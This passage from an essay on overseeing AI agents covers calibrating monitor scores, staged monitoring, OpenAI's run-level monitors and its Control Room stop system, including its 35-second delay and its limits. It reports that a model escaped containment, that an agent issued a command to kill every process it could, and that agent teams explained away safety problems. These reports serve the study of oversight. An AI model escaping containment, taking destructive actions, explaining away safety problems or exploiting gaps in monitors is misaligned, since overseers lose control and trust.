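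A missing column does little extra harm while the old table still exists, so the overseer should wait. But if the agent is deleting the old records as it goes, every batch may destroy data that nobody can replace, and the overseer should probably stop it at once, despite the outage.

Some databases can run a migration as a single transaction, so cancelling it returns everything to its original state. In that case a halt is safer than a hold, because a paused transaction can keep its locks.

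Before a migration starts, an overseer should test the backup and ask the agent or an engineer where the migration can safely pause and how to reverse it. The overseer is unlikely to work this out while the migration is running. This advice is inferred from how databases work, not from experiments with overseers.

### If the overseer is an AI monitor

An AI monitor's equivalent of discomfort is a score. An anomaly score measures how unusual an action is, while a risk score is meant to indicate how likely the action is to do harm. Deleting atlas_v2 might get a high anomaly score just because the agent has never deleted 400 gigabytes before.

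Either kind of score has to be compared with results before it can be read as a probability. A company could take 200 past actions with similar scores and ask people who haven't seen the scores to judge whether each action was harmful. If 20 were, a score in that range means about a 10% chance of harm, and the company can apply the same thresholds for holding and stopping as it would for a person.

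The company should also audit actions that the monitor let through. At the costs assumed for atlas_v2, the monitor should hold any action with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the actions it passes are harmful, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 of them at random and find none harmful. They would have to repeat the audit whenever the model behind the agent or the monitor changed. This is a lot of work, and few companies will do it for every agent.

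Monitoring in stages can save effort. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes simple detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) and pass doubtful cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the whole system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

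For long-running agents, OpenAI uses a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of judging each action alone. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity.

In one of those low-severity cases, an agent responded to a frozen system with a command to kill every process it was allowed to. The command timed out and did no harm. But an overseer at the time couldn't have counted on that, and a company that grades misses by their outcomes will underestimate how dangerous they were.

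The replay also contained only runs that had gone wrong, so it couldn't measure false alarms. OpenAI reports that it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned the system to interrupt less often. Starting conservative and then loosening is sensible, provided that someone counts misses during the tuning.

A monitor can place a hold by itself when a hold would cause little disruption. It should call a person when it can't check the remaining question, such as whether the user wanted atlas_v2 deleted. The person needs to see both the agent's explanation and what the action will change. If nobody answers, a deletion should stay on hold, while a migration should continue to its next safe point and wait there. These recommendations are all inferred.

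OpenAI's August 2026 rules treat uncertainty similarly. When the monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. When the stakes are that high, it is right to require justification for continuing rather than for pausing. But the agent could finish deleting atlas_v2 well within 30 minutes, so overseers should pause an irreversible action before they investigate the alarm.

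### Making sure the stop works

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes a September 2026 incident in which a person acknowledged the monitor's alert within three minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. An overseer's judgement is of little use if the shutdown mechanism doesn't work, so companies should test both.

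OpenAI now has a central system for stopping models across its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system is one of several layers of protection, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes for each stage from training to public release.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitor can either raise an alert or pause a job, depending on the risk. To pause a job, it sends the job's ID to Control Room, and the system then blocks the job's next request for model output. The pause can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system stores permissions for a short time, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the system blocks all requests for model output until Control Room is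 working again.

Refusing by default suits research jobs, which can usually survive an abrupt stop. It would suit a live migration less well, because the stop could come mid-batch. Thirty-five seconds is also slow for atlas_v2, though it is fast for a training run. By this description, Control Room cuts off the model's output, which wouldn't necessarily end a delete command already running.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also requires that overseers of high-risk AI systems be able to interrupt them and bring them to a halt in a safe state. An agent that tidies an ordinary server would probably not count as high-risk. Dhanorkar and colleagues object that frameworks like the Act are based on the assumption that people can oversee AI, without close examination of what that looks like in practice.

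### Support for the overseer

Whether an overseer pauses the agent also depends on what they expect to happen if they are wrong. The nurses who feared colleagues' reactions to an unnecessary call had good reason to wait too long before calling. A company should therefore not penalise false alarms that were reasonable given what the overseer knew at the time. No experiment described here has tested whether such a policy helps people supervising agents intervene better.

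To make that judgement possible, overseers should write a short note before they know the outcome. It could record what looked odd, how likely they thought harm was and what they did. Petrov's case shows how hard it is to reconstruct these details later. The notes also let a company check the overseer's estimates. If an overseer has rated 50 actions as 10% likely to be harmful, about five should turn out to be harmful. This advice is also inferred.

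Managers can also plant test cases, such as a directory of worthless files that looks important. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks among the ways OpenAI evaluates its AI monitors, and similar tests should work for people. Overseers should know that such tests happen but not when. The tests should be rare, or people will learn to expect trouble far more often than it occurs.

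Finally, a specific person should be responsible for the decision. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this with AI agents. A manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, which built a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis. For the three models with the largest gaps, the teams' programs caught 35 to 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe, and more likely to ignore or explain away problems they found.

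Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did telling agents to report concerns to the manager. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety document with a designated safety lead, an agent with the authority to change any file. Part of the improvement came from the document making the agents more conservative. Greater safety also cost more in this task, because catching more cases meant spending more on treatment.

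People may not respond as these agents did, so applying the result to human overseers is an inference. The result is compatible with *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which argues that the builders and deployers of agents should share responsibility for oversight, because users can't intervene in time unless others have given them enough knowledge, visibility and control. A company can share that work widely and still name one person to decide what happens to atlas_v2, with a deputy for when that person is asleep.
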